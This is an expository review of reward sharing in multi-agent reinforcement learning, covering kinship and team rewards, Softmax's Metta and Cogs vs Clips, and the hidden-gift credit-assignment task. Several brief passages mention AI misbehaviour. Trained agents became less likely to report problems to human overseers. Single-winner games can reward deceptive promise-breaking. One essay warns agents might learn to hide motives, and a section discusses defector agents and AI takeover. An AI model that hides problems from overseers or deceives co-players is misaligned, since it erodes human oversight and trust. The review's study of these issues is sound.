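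With three players, how much of its own reward each can keep depends on who receives the stakes. Willis and colleagues compare two games in which defecting gains a player 1 point and cooperating gives its co-players 3 points in total. In the first game, the 3 points are split between both co-players, and each player can keep at most 3/5 of its own reward and still have no reason to defect. In the second, all 3 points go to the next player in a circle. If players in the second game share equally with everyone, the limit is still 3/5, because half of what each shares goes to a player whose choice doesn't affect it. If each gives a stake only to the player whose choice does affect it, the limit rises to 3/4.

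No such formula exists for a game like Cleanup, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* estimates the level by training agents. Seven agents first learned selfishly, then gave away a growing share of their rewards until collective return was about as high as they could make it. In a version of Harvest, they could keep about 29 per cent, which makes an agent's own point count 2.5 times as much as a point earned by any one co-player. In a version of Cleanup, they could keep about 25 per cent, which makes it count twice as much. Under a team reward, the points would count equally. In both games, new agents trained at the estimated level did better than agents trained on a team reward, perhaps because a larger personal stake makes credit assignment easier. The agents did not divide the work evenly, though. In a recorded Cleanup run, one agent cleaned full-time and picked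 no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others earned.

### Six networks for three agents

*Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath, 2022) tests how different matrices affect behaviour. It expands a three-page paper of the same title by Haeri (2021). Three agents move around a plane with three landmarks, and each earns a reward for being close to any landmark. Agent 3 is slow and may not reach a landmark before the episode ends. The agents can push one another. All weights in the matrices are 0 or 1.

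| Network | Whose rewards count | What the trained agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Each agent's own | Agents 1 and 2 reached landmarks, sometimes pushing agent 3 away from a nearer one. Agent 3 earned little. |
| Communitarian | Everyone's, for everyone | A fast agent pushed agent 3 to a landmark before going to its own. All three earned similar amounts. |
| Authoritarian | Agents 1 and 2: their own and agent 3's. Agent 3: its own | One or both fast agents helped agent 3 first, then went to landmarks themselves. |
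| Collapsed authoritarian | Agent 3's only, for everyone | The fast agents took agent 3 to a landmark, then hovered around it or wandered off. They earned very little themselves. |
| Tribal | Each agent's own and the next agent's, in a circle | All three earned comparable amounts. |
| Collapsed tribal | The next agent's only, in a circle | Agent 2 helped agent 3 and stayed beside it. Agent 1 did badly. |

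The last row shows how rows and columns differ. Agent 1 did badly because agent 3, the only agent with a stake in agent 1's return, was too slow to help.

The experiment supports the claim that the matrix shapes behaviour, but the weights were not the only thing at work. Haeri and colleagues multiplied the related agents' rewards together instead of adding them up, because this performed much better:

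$$u_i=\prod_{j=1}^{n} r_j^{\,w_{ij}}$$

An agent's own reward is 0 until it comes within 0.2 units of a landmark, and then lies between about 0.67 and 1. Because these rewards are multiplied, a communitarian agent gets 0 unless all three agents reach landmarks. If the rewards were added, it would get up to 2 out of a possible 3 when only two agents did. Some of the helpfulness may therefore come from the multiplication. The agents also trained and were tested together, with the landmarks always in the same places.

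### Random and uncertain stakes

In reward-sharing networks, an agent helps another because its reward includes the other agent's. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) gave agents a stake in one another's reward only during training, then tested whether they would keep cooperating when each agent's reward was only its own payoff.

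At the start of every training episode, the method randomly divides the agents into groups, which may contain only one agent. For each agent, it draws a weight between 0 and 1 for the agent's own reward and for the reward of each other member of its group, then rescales the agent's weights to add up to 1. Weights between groups are 0. If an agent with one partner has initial weights of 0.6 for itself and 0.2 for its partner, it gets 0.75 of its own reward and 0.25 of its partner's.

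Agents see these weights only through noise. Agent *k* observes

$$\tilde w_{ij}^{\,k}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(w_{ij},\,\Sigma_{ij}^{\,k}\right)$$

where Σ, the amount of noise, varies at random between 0 and a chosen maximum, separately for each observer and each relationship. Agents know how noisy each observation is. The idea is that an agent unsure whether a co-player is a friend has to watch what the co-player does and react to it. The original selfish game is one of the cases this procedure can generate, the one with no stakes and no noise, and Baker tested the agents there.

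The main test was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and −2 for being exploited. By the earlier arithmetic, the threshold for this game is 1/3. With two agents, the random draw puts a player above the threshold in three episodes out of eight, so agents meet a mix of co-players, only some of whom have reason to cooperate.

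Agents trained on random stakes in one another's return still cooperated with one another after the stakes were removed, while agents trained selfishly always defected. Their cooperation depended on the other player's behavior, since they defected more often against a program that always defects than against one that always cooperates. This reciprocity was more stable when agents saw the stakes with noise, but the noise had to differ between agents. When all agents saw the same noisy stakes, they ended up always defecting. When they saw different values but had equal uncertainty, they cooperated but often let a constant defector exploit them. Reciprocity never appeared when the stakes were close to an equal split, as in an ordinary team, and there was no noise.

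Reputation was weaker. Three agents took turns, with two playing while the third watched. Agents usually treated a stranger according to how they had seen it treat others, but when they had to choose between a former cooperative partner and a known defector, they were far from perfect at telling the two apart.

Agents trained on random stakes also formed teams. In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents repeatedly choose a partner or sit out. Two agents who choose each other get a reward of 2 each. If a choice is not returned, the chooser loses 2 and the chosen agent gains 1. Sitting out gives 0. Selfishly trained agents formed no teams and got no reward, whereas agents trained on random stakes formed pairs that often lasted most of the episode. Team formation was less complete in Oasis, a simulated physical world with enough food for two of the three agents. Agents died less often than after selfish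 training, and in some runs two of them kept the third from the food, but a pair trained as a fixed team controlled the food more reliably.

These results are evidence of a disposition that does not need a continuing stake in others, at least in the games where the agents trained. The evidence on new co-players is thin because it comes only from simple scripted programs and copies of the agents. The repeated game also ended at an unpredictable time in training, and agents never knew an episode's length in advance. A selfish player can do well in such a game by reciprocating, so the random stakes may have helped agents find a good selfish strategy without making them care about others.

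### Weights from genetic similarity

A designer can base stakes on kinship instead of choosing them by hand or at random. Biologists explain much altruism by inclusive fitness, the idea that natural selection can favour helping relatives because they carry copies of the helper's genes. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) bases its reward on this idea, replacing all-or-nothing teams with families whose members cooperate to different degrees.

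*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) gives each agent a list of genes and sets the weight between two agents, *h*, to the fraction of positions at which their genes match. Agents with genes 1111 and 1110 have *h* = 3/4. Each agent keeps all of its own payoff and adds *h* times the other's, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma above it should cooperate once *h* exceeds 1/3. This is the same threshold as *w* = 1/4, which puts a weight of 1/4 on the other agent's payoff and 3/4 on the agent's own, a ratio of 1/3. In general, an agent should cooperate when *c* < *hb*, where *c* is the payoff it gives up and *b* is the payoff the other agent gains. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule.

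Rosseau and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 64 agents, one for each possible list of six two-valued genes, played Prisoner's Dilemmas against one another. They could tell opponents apart but could not see their genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose relatedness to them was above the threshold that Hamilton's rule predicts, and without the inclusive reward they all defected. In the second, agents could not tell opponents apart, but relatives were more likely to be neighbours. Cooperation spread further when agents met fewer non-relatives and when cooperating brought a larger benefit.

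The agents considered only their immediate reward, and the reward made cooperating the better choice exactly when Hamilton's rule holds. The first experiment therefore shows only that simple learners can find the better of two actions for each opponent, not that a kinship reward creates social intelligence.

The larger claims are hypotheses that Rosseau and colleagues had not yet tested in Neural MMO, an online-game-like world in which agents gather food and fight. They expect that agents there would reproduce and mutate, and that each new strategy would force the others to improve. They also imagine three types of agent, A, B and C. A shares 60 per cent of its genes with B and with C, while B and C share only 20 per cent with each other. If food is scarce, B and C might attack each other, and A might mediate or side with one of them.

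### How agents treat outsiders

The kinship experiment already contains outsiders. If cooperating costs 40 per cent of the benefit it gives, an agent with six genes should cooperate with the 41 others that match it on at least half of them and defect against the remaining 22. These outsiders are worse off than they would be if everyone cooperated. Giving their return a weight of zero removes the agent's reason to help them, but does not by itself reward it for hurting them. Any incentive to harm them has to come from the situation.

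Scarcity is one such situation. In Oasis, a single agent suffered as much as 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode, which is consistent with the other two keeping it away from the food. This happened in the selfish test, so a temporary stake in training can leave lasting coalitions against outsiders as well as lasting cooperation. Agents can also turn on outsiders when attacking insiders carries a larger penalty. In *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022), simulated agents have a need for affiliation and receive a smaller penalty for attacking those with whom they have weak ties. After two groups met, violence increased and agents redirected their attacks towards the other group. Those agents have no stake in one another's returns, so the parallel with reward sharing is loose.

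The most direct test is *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022), which divided 30 agents into five teams whose members shared rewards equally. It paired agents at random for Prisoner's Dilemmas, and each agent could see its opponent's team. An agent lost 1 point by cooperating. When this gave its opponent 2 points, agents cooperated with teammates and defected against everyone else. When it gave 5, they learned to cooperate with outsiders too, although doing so lost their own team a point each time and gained it nothing directly.

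So agents do not inevitably favour their own group, even when they have no stake in outsiders. A follow-up, *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022), suggests that this happens because sharing makes rewards less variable and successful games with teammates strongly reinforce cooperation in general. If that is right, generosity to outsiders is a side effect of how these agents learn, and agents better at credit assignment might not be generous. In the same study, cooperation fell as its cost rose from 1 to 3 with the benefit fixed at 5.

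Teams can also exploit one another without attacking. When Radke and colleagues ran Cleanup with three teams of two, two teams typically each had one member clean while both members of the third picked apples. Collective return was higher than when all six agents shared one reward, but the third team free-rode on the other two.

In all these team experiments, the outsiders had trained alongside the agents they met, so the results provide little evidence about how an agent with strong ties would treat a stranger.

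### Imposed and learned weights

Fixed weights do not change with a co-player's behaviour, so an agent with a permanent stake above the threshold keeps helping a partner that exploits it, whereas Baker's agents learned to withdraw cooperation. The designer also has to know in advance who affects whom, as the circular three-player game shows, and how much sharing is too much. In Cleanup, Radke and colleagues gave six agents a mix of 20 per cent own reward and 80 per cent group reward, and collective return was 33 per cent higher than with full sharing. Under full sharing, four agents cleaned and only two picked apples, while the 20 per cent own reward led two of the cleaners to pick apples instead.

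Several projects let agents decide how to share rewards. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023) lets agents acquire shares in one another's returns, as on a stock market, which promoted cooperation in social dilemmas. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes agents that learn how to share rewards by reducing an estimate of how much selfish play harms the group. This left every agent better off in several social dilemmas. In *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023), agents playing Cleanup periodically adjust how much weight they put on themselves, their team and everyone.

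A selfish agent can benefit from giving a co-player a stake in its return, because the co-player then has a reason to help it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who each give the other slightly more than a quarter of their payoffs earn 3 points each instead of 1. But the agreement has to bind both players, since one that receives a share and gives none can still profit by defecting.

Agents that learn their stake in one another's return may treat outsiders no better than agents whose stake is designed. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), simulated agents evolved to feed their kin without any reward for kinship. The only help the designers gave them was the ability to tell adults, infants and their own offspring apart. Their preference for relatives evolved, whereas Rosseau and colleagues had written it into the reward.

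## Softmax's Metta and Cogs vs Clips: kinship rewards and team scores

Metta is an open-source grid world in which agents have a larger stake in the rewards of close kin than in those of strangers. It was built by Softmax, a research lab run by Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI. Softmax later built Cogs vs Clips, a game with a team score, and then a platform of leagues in which many games have a single winner. Softmax has published its software and argued at length for its approach, but it has published no experiment showing that kinship rewards or team scores make agents more cooperative.

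### The Metta grid world

Agents in Metta see only the squares near them. They collect diamonds, convert them to energy at charging stations, and use the energy at a "heart altar" to get reward. Every action also uses energy, so an agent that wanders or fights too much has less left for the altar. An attack temporarily freezes its target and lets the attacker steal resources. A shield absorbs attacks but drains energy while it is on. Agents can also share energy or resources and use markers to communicate.

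Kinship scores determine how much of a stake agents have in one another. Metta AI, the project's description, lists three schemes: a random score for each pair of agents, teams whose members are kin, and larger groups such as hives, clans and families. The designers expect agents to coordinate with close kin, negotiate with more distant kin and compete with strangers. They give no formula for how kinship affects reward. If the score acts as a weight on the other agent's reward, as in a reward-sharing network, an agent gains little by robbing a close relative because it shares the relative's loss. When it robs a stranger, it loses only the energy used in the attack.

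Abrantes and colleagues proposed kinship rewards in 2020, and Baker gave agents random stakes in one another's rewards the same year, so this reward sharing is less novel than Metta AI claims. Metta contributes a richer setting, in which agents can feed, signal to and rob both relatives and strangers. The designers also planned to add mate selection, in which agents would give something up to share future rewards. They hoped agents would become more intelligent by competing to signal their worth as partners.

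The project's hypothesis is that social bonds "akin to love in biological systems" are crucial to developing cooperative AI. Part of the argument is that a game against other learners gets harder as they improve, so it keeps rewarding greater intelligence. Metta AI adds that purely competitive games often settle into a Nash equilibrium, and that cooperation gives agents more ways to behave. But cooperative games also have Nash equilibria, including bad ones. For example, if a task needs two agents and neither has started, neither gains by starting alone.

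### Organic alignment

Softmax calls its goal organic alignment. *Align to flourish* defines this as individuals who depend on one another taking on a shared goal, the flourishing of their group. Each member finds a role that helps the group do well. The analogy is to the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs but both keep the organism alive.

Softmax contrasts organic alignment with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. It argues that hierarchical alignment works until the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter than whoever is in charge. Softmax assumes that an organically aligned agent would instead get better at aligning itself as it got smarter. But intelligence that helps an agent find its place in a group can also help it exploit the group. In the experiments by Leibo and colleagues, larger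 neural networks made agents more aggressive in one game and more cooperative in another.

Neither a kinship score nor a team score is organic alignment by Softmax's definition, because the designer gives each agent its stake in the others, whereas an organically aligned agent would take on the group's goal itself. At most, training with these rewards could prepare agents for it. Shear described such a plan in The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* (2025). He said current agents are bad at working out what others want, judging how others will read their behaviour, and foreseeing which actions would give them goals they would now reject. Softmax would therefore train agents on as many social situations as possible, including ones where teams form, break up or change the rules, and then fine-tune them for particular uses, much as developers train a language model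 on all kinds of text before specialising it.

Such training might well teach agents to predict each other, but it is less clear why it would teach them to care about each other. A swindler also needs to know what people want and how they will interpret an action.

### Cogs vs Clips

The Alignment League Benchmark is Softmax's planned suite of games for measuring how well an agent works with other AIs and people. In Cogs vs Clips, the first game, the agents are "Cogs" on an asteroid. According to Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark*, they gather resources, manage their energy, operate assemblers together and rescue facilities from a hostile swarm called the Clips. Their goal is to produce and protect items called HEARTs. They can communicate only by moving and by showing emotes, such as a heart, so they must develop conventions for what these signals mean. The team receives one score.

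Softmax's *CoGames*, the documentation for the software package that contained the game, describes a later version in which teams capture and defend sites called junctions. At every time step, agents receive a reward proportional to the territory they control, so a junction held from step 200 to the end of a 1,000-step episode adds to the team's reward for 800 steps. The four roles are Miners, who gather resources; Aligners, who capture neutral junctions; Scramblers, who disrupt enemy junctions; and Scouts. No role can succeed alone, since Aligners need the Miners' resources and cannot advance until Scramblers have cleared enemy territory.

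Frequent rewards give agents earlier feedback on how the team is doing, but an idle Miner is still rewarded for junctions its teammates hold, so the design allows lazy agents. The interdependent roles may reduce the problem, because a team with an idle Miner should eventually run short of resources, but the whole team shares that loss too.

### Scoring by random team assignment

A team score does not show how much each member contributed. Softmax addresses this by drawing teams at random from a population of policies and seeing which policies' teams do better. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, play in pairs.

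| Team | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 10 |
| A and C | 8 |
| B and C | 4 |

A's teams average 9, B's average 7 and C's average 6, so A ranks first. CoGames used a related measure, Value Over Replacement Policy (VORP), which takes the average score of teams that include an agent and subtracts the average score of teams drawn only from the other policies in the pool. In this example, A gets 9 − 4 = 5, B gets 7 − 8 = −1 and C gets 6 − 10 = −4. B's score is negative because teams of A and C average 8, while teams that include B average 7. B may still be useful, and its score might turn positive in a weaker pool.

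Neither measure shows *why* A's teams do well. Here are two accounts of what each agent gathered, both of which fit the scores exactly.

| Team | If A is a strong worker | If A is a good helper |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A gathers 7, B gathers 3 | A gathers 0, B gathers 10 |
| A and C | A gathers 7, C gathers 1 | A gathers 0, C gathers 8 |
| B and C | B gathers 3, C gathers 1 | B gathers 2, C gathers 2 |

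In the middle column, A ignores its partners and gathers more than they do, while in the right-hand column it gathers nothing and spends its time supplying and protecting its partner. A low average is just as ambiguous, because C may be clumsy or may be a capable agent whose developer trained it to hoard resources. Averaging over random teams therefore mixes skill with willingness to cooperate. Playing more matches would make the average more precise but wouldn't separate the two.

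Records of who gathered what and who helped whom would distinguish between the two accounts in the table. They would not show whether an agent helps when helping lowers its own reward, because under a collective score a selfish agent has as much reason to help as a generous one. Testing that would require rewarding agents individually and making help reduce the helper's reward.

Random teams are still a sensible way to test how an agent copes with new co-players, provided it hasn't already played with them. In CoGames, developers could run their policy with policies from the pool before submitting it, so a high score might reflect practice with particular partners. New submissions also started in a qualifying pool and moved to a competition pool if they scored above a threshold, so the quality of a policy's partners depended partly on its own score.

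### From CoGames to Coworld

Softmax retired CoGames in 2026. The package's final release, *cogames* (2026), came out at the end of May and contains little besides a notice directing users to a new platform, Coworld. Some core code moved elsewhere, but the training and play commands and the built-in game configurations did not, because they depended on infrastructure that no longer exists. Cogs vs Clips is still available, and Softmax's *Play Cogs vs Clips Daily* gives instructions for entering a Coworld league for the game.

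Softmax's *Coworld* describes a cycle in which developers run an episode, inspect what happened and improve their player. Each game's author decides its rules and how it reports results, while Softmax schedules the leagues and stores the records. The platform therefore does not require a team score, and many of the 44 games listed in Softmax's *Observatory* reward something else.

In Cogsul, for example, language-model agents negotiate, give one another Hearts and elect a consul who taxes everyone and divides the proceeds. The agent with the most Hearts at the end wins. In Cogherence, three to six agents can make non-binding promises, and the one with the most hearts wins. Zero Sum starts with eight teams of two and ends with the last surviving pair competing against each other. Agents may cooperate in all three games, but only as a means of winning. An agent that keeps its promises until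 the final round and then breaks them could win.

Other games on the platform are closer to the original benchmark. Jumper is a cooperative game in which players stand on one another to cross pits and reach a flag. In one format of Paintbot, a capture-the-flag game, each team combines policies from two entrants. This tests cooperation with other developers' agents, though the goal is to beat the opposing team. In Tribal Village, by contrast, one policy controls all six members of a village, so good teamwork shows only that the policy can coordinate with itself.

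The competitive games fit Shear's plan to train agents on every kind of social situation, but they make league tables weaker evidence of organic alignment. A high rank shows that an agent is good at a game, and in a single-winner game this may include skill at misleading others.

### Reinforcement learning from social evolution

Agarwal (2026) proposed a different reward in *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay Softmax published in April. The essay begins with an online poll in which everyone chooses a red or a blue button. If more than half choose blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who chose red live. Choosing red guarantees survival, but everyone survives only if a majority choose blue or all choose red.

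Agarwal reports that language models often chose blue when they answered quickly and red when they reasoned at length, but cautions that this is not conclusive because small changes in wording alter the answers. Agarwal's explanation is that training models to be helpful gives them cooperative habits, while training on mathematics and code teaches them to treat everyone else's choice as fixed and find the best response to it.

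Even with a collective reward, an agent that cares about everyone still has to predict how the others will vote. Suppose there are 100 voters and the reward equals the number of survivors. If 30 choose blue, 30 die, and if 49 choose blue, 49 die, but if 51 do, nobody dies. One more blue vote saves lives only if it tips the result. Otherwise it either changes nothing or adds a death. Agarwal points out that the best choice is to vote with the majority, and that a population does worst when its members can't predict how the group will vote.

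The proposal, called reinforcement learning from social evolution (RLSE), is to train models on problems like this. Models would be rewarded for reasoning well about other reasoners and finding forms of cooperation that last even when agents have incentives to defect, rather than for pleasing a human rater, finding a known answer or winning an episode at any cost. Agarwal wants environments in which reputation, coalitions, public goods and the repair of broken trust have real consequences. The analogy is with programming, where models improved greatly once they could train on code whose results a computer could check.

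That analogy is the weak point, because a program can be tested but there is no comparable test of whether a cooperative arrangement is good. For example, agents that share a monopoly's profits cooperate stably at their customers' expense. Agarwal provides no reward function that would exclude such a case, and no environment or training run. Agarwal also concedes that evolution among many agents has produced cancers and arms races, and that AI agents might learn to hide their motives faster in such a setting.

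### Published results

Softmax's *Essays and research* lists essays and overviews up to October 2026, but no paper reporting results from training agents or testing transfer. Softmax's *Media* lists a July 2025 talk as a technical overview of how the company uses multi-agent reinforcement learning to evolve cooperation, but a talk can't replace an experiment reported in enough detail for others to check. In the 2025 interview, Shear spoke of "really interesting progress" but gave no figures.

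Softmax has published software, rules and league rankings, but no comparison of agents trained with and without kinship scores. That comparison is the minimum needed to test its original hypothesis. A better experiment would also remove the scores after training, as Baker did with random stakes, and introduce unfamiliar co-players. Softmax has also published no evidence that training in Cogs vs Clips helps agents in new games. It nonetheless tells developers on its website, without giving evidence, that the skills their agents earn in its leagues, including cooperation and negotiation, "carry into the real world."

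Another company's results show what such evidence might look like and why the outcome is hard to predict. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in organisations of up to nine agents, all running on the same model and learning from one team reward. Average performance on 16 benchmarks held out from training rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent, so the training transferred to new tasks, though the partners were still copies of the same model. In separate tests of collective action, cooperation did not improve uniformly and depended on incentives and enforcement.

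The agents also refused almost every harmful action throughout training, but in two of three oversight scenarios they became less likely to report problems to humans. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, though their experiments do not isolate the cause. This matters for organic alignment because agents could become better colleagues to one another without becoming more open with people outside their group.

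### When attackers have the advantage

Softmax's approach relies on cooperation being stable. Shear describes a healthy group as an attractor, a pattern to which its members keep returning after small disturbances. Critics object that this stability depends on the balance between attack and defence. A group that can contain most defectors and repair the damage can survive a few, but almost universal cooperation is not enough if a single defector can do irreparable harm. If a group has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each such attack, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent.

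Shear replies that a body needs both cells that generally try to stay aligned and an immune system for when they fail. In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear* (2025), he accepts that some agents will "get cancer", just as some people break away from society, which makes police necessary. He wants a great many AIs instead of one, so that others remain if one goes wrong. He also expects most of them not to seek total power, because an agent that sees itself as part of a larger whole would recognise that taking over would damage that whole.

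This reply gives reasons to expect fewer attackers and adds a defence against those that remain. It does not show that the defence would hold if attacking were much easier than defending. Shear says he would accept a legal cap on the power of AI tools, which could narrow an attacker's advantage, but the organically aligned agents he wants to build could themselves become very powerful. Metta would be convenient for studying this problem, because researchers could gradually make attacks require fewer resources and shields require more, and find the point at which agents trained to cooperate can no longer protect themselves from agents that were not.

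## The hidden-gift task: helpful acts that a shared reward fails to teach

In Cleanup and the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents fail to cooperate because defecting earns them more. A team reward removes that conflict of interest, yet agents trained with a team reward often do little or nothing useful. These lazy agents would score higher if they worked, but they have not learned to. In the hidden-gift task, an extreme case, an agent loses nothing by helping and would earn more if it did, but most algorithms tested on the task never learn to help.

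### How teammates' work hides an agent's own

Suppose *n* agents contribute independent amounts X_1 to X_n, each with variance σ², and every agent receives the total as its reward:

$$G=\sum_{j=1}^{n}X_j,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(G)=n\sigma^2,\qquad \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}=\frac{1}{n}$$

An agent's own contribution accounts for half the variance in its reward when it works in a pair, but only a tenth in a team of ten. The rest is noise that the agent's actions do not affect.

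This noise slows learning. If working adds 1 point to the team's return compared with idling, and each teammate's contribution has a standard deviation of 2, an agent with one teammate needs about 32 episodes of working and 32 of idling to estimate the difference with a standard error of half a point. With nine teammates, it needs 288 of each. Meanwhile, an idle agent receives a high reward whenever its teammates do well, and training reinforces the idling.

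### Subtracting what the agent did not cause

In policy-gradient methods, an agent makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, analyse what happens when training subtracts a baseline B_i from the team reward. If the baseline does not depend on agent *i*'s own action, then

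$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i)\,(G-B_i)\right]=\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\mathbb{E}[G]$$

where θ_i is the agent's parameters. The right-hand side is the direction that most improves the team's return, and it is the same for every such baseline, including zero. A plain team reward therefore already pushes each agent in the right direction on average. A good baseline only reduces the noise.

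A difference reward uses the return the team would have got without the agent:

$$D_i=G(\mathbf{a})-G(\mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

Here **a** is all the agents' actions and **a**_{−i} is the same actions without agent *i*'s. If three agents contribute 4, 3 and 0, a team reward gives each of them 7, while difference rewards give them 4, 3 and 0. The noise from teammates disappears in this example because the team reward is the sum of the individual contributions. But calculating difference rewards requires knowing what would have happened without the agent, which usually means running the episode again or building a model of it.

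A counterfactual baseline keeps the agent in the team and asks how its action compares with what it usually does. COMA, the best-known method of this kind, trains a critic, a network Q that estimates the team's return from the state and everybody's actions, and computes

$$A_i=Q(s,\mathbf{a})-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid o_i)\,Q\big(s,(a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big)$$

where o_i is what the agent observes. Suppose the critic expects a return of 6 if an agent works and 1 if it idles, and the agent works a fifth of the time. The baseline is 2, so working earns a signal of +4 and idling −1. The critic must see everyone's actions during training, though the agents can act without it afterwards.

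Value decomposition does not subtract anything. Each agent learns a value Q_i for its own actions, and training fits a combination of these values to the team's return. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add them up. QMIX, which *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) describes as splitting team value into individual utilities, allows any combination *f* in which raising one agent's value never lowers the total:

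$$\text{VDN: } Q_{\text{tot}}=\sum_i Q_i(o_i,a_i),\qquad \text{QMIX: } Q_{\text{tot}}=f(Q_1,\dots,Q_n;s),\quad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0$$

Because of this condition, each agent can choose the action with its own highest value, and together these choices maximise the estimated team value.

Ben-Gal and Tong tested a removal-based signal, a relative of the difference reward, on language models solving school mathematics problems. Each model proposed an answer, and a router chose one to submit. With nine models, the removal signal led to faster learning than the shared reward and worked at twice the learning rate. With three models, there was no clear difference between the signals in training. This pattern is consistent with larger teams having more noise to remove.

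### One key, two doors

Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a 2026 journal article, designed a task that defeats most of these methods. Two agents move around a four-by-four grid that contains a locked door for each of them and a single key, all in random places. An agent sees its own square and the eight around it. It can move forward, turn left or right, pick up the key, drop it, and open its door. Success takes four steps:

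1. One agent picks up the key.
2. It opens its own door and receives 0.5.
3. It drops the key.
4. The other agent picks up the key and opens its own door, for which it receives 0.5. Both agents then receive a further 1.

The episode ends at that point, or after 150 steps. If d_i is 1 when agent *i* has opened its door and 0 otherwise, each agent's return before discounting is

$$R_i=0.5\,d_i+d_1d_2$$

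An agent that opens its door and keeps the key gets a reward of 0.5. If it drops the key, its expected reward is 0.5 + *p*, where *p* is the chance that its partner then finds the key and opens the other door. The first agent has no further use for the key, so it loses nothing by dropping it, and there is no social dilemma.

The gift is hidden because an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner left it or it was there from the start. The agent therefore cannot recognise a generous partner and return the favour. Malenfant and Richards call the task Manitokan, after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for whoever came by next.

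The agent giving the key away has a harder problem. Its reward for dropping the key comes many steps later and depends on a partner that may not yet have learned to use keys. Suppose *p* is 0.05 early in training. A well-timed drop is then worth 0.05, but a drop before the agent reaches its own door can reduce its reward by 0.5. If the agent makes both kinds of drop equally often, it loses an average of 0.225 per drop. An agent that has not learned to tell the two situations apart will learn to keep the key.

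### Which algorithms failed

Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, including COMA, VDN, QMIX and a plain policy gradient. All nine ended up opening both doors less often than agents acting at random, which do so in only a few per cent of episodes. The value-decomposition methods stopped dropping the key and became worse at opening even one door. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, learned to open individual doors but almost never dropped the key.

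VDN has a further difficulty, because a sum cannot represent the value of an act that pays only if somebody else acts too. Once the first door is open, the additional reward is:

| | Partner fetches the key | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Drop the key** | 1 | 0 |
| **Keep the key** | 0 | 0 |

If the total is a sum of one number per agent, the three zeros mean the fourth entry must also be zero. QMIX can represent this table and still failed, so this constraint cannot be the whole explanation. Noise reduction also helps little when almost no episode ends in the collective reward. COMA's critic, for instance, cannot estimate the benefit of a well-timed drop until training has included enough such drops that led to the reward.

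Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help any of the four algorithms tested this way. Telling them their own last action helped only the plain policy gradient, whose success rate rose to several tens of per cent, while COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed. All the agents had some memory, so one that observed its last action could connect dropping the key with the reward that came later. Without that information, the gift was partly hidden even from the giver. Success fell almost to zero when the researchers gave agents their last eight actions in shuffled order, so the order of events mattered too.

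Malenfant and Richards do not fully explain why PPO-based agents failed, but they suggest that PPO's limit on the size of each update may be unsuited to a reward that depends on a changing partner. PPO can learn well from team rewards in other settings. Zarov and colleagues cite experiments in the video game StarCraft in which PPO agents trained on the team reward alone matched methods designed for credit assignment.

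The researchers also changed the reward for the policy-gradient agents that could see their last action. With only the individual reward, these agents never opened both doors. With only the collective reward, which makes the task a pure team problem, they opened both doors much less often than with both rewards. The 0.5 reward for opening a door seems to help by first teaching agents to use the key, because an agent that cannot use a key does not benefit from being given one. A bonus for dropping the key at the right moment sped up learning but did not make success reliable. A penalty for holding the key too long led agents to avoid the key altogether.

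Even the successful agents may have learned a routine with a particular partner rather than a general habit of leaving the key. When the researchers randomized which agent moved first in each episode, the success rate fell almost to zero. They did not test agents with new partners.

### Allowing for a partner that is still learning

The successful agents were also erratic, with success rates that varied a great deal during training. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to the partner's learning. The value of dropping the key depends on what the partner does next, and that changes with every update. Their remedy separates the agent's objective into an individual part and a collective part, J_c, and adds a term for the collective part to the policy gradient:

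$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i\,Q_i+\nabla_{\theta_i}\nabla_{\theta_j}J_c(\theta_j)\,\Psi_i\right],\qquad \Psi_i=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_i^c]}$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second describes how the partner's gradient for the collective reward changes with the agent's own parameters. Ψ_i scales this by how random the agent's policy π_i^c is when the collective reward arrives. In the "self-correction" version, the agent replaces the partner's parameters θ_j with its own, θ_i.

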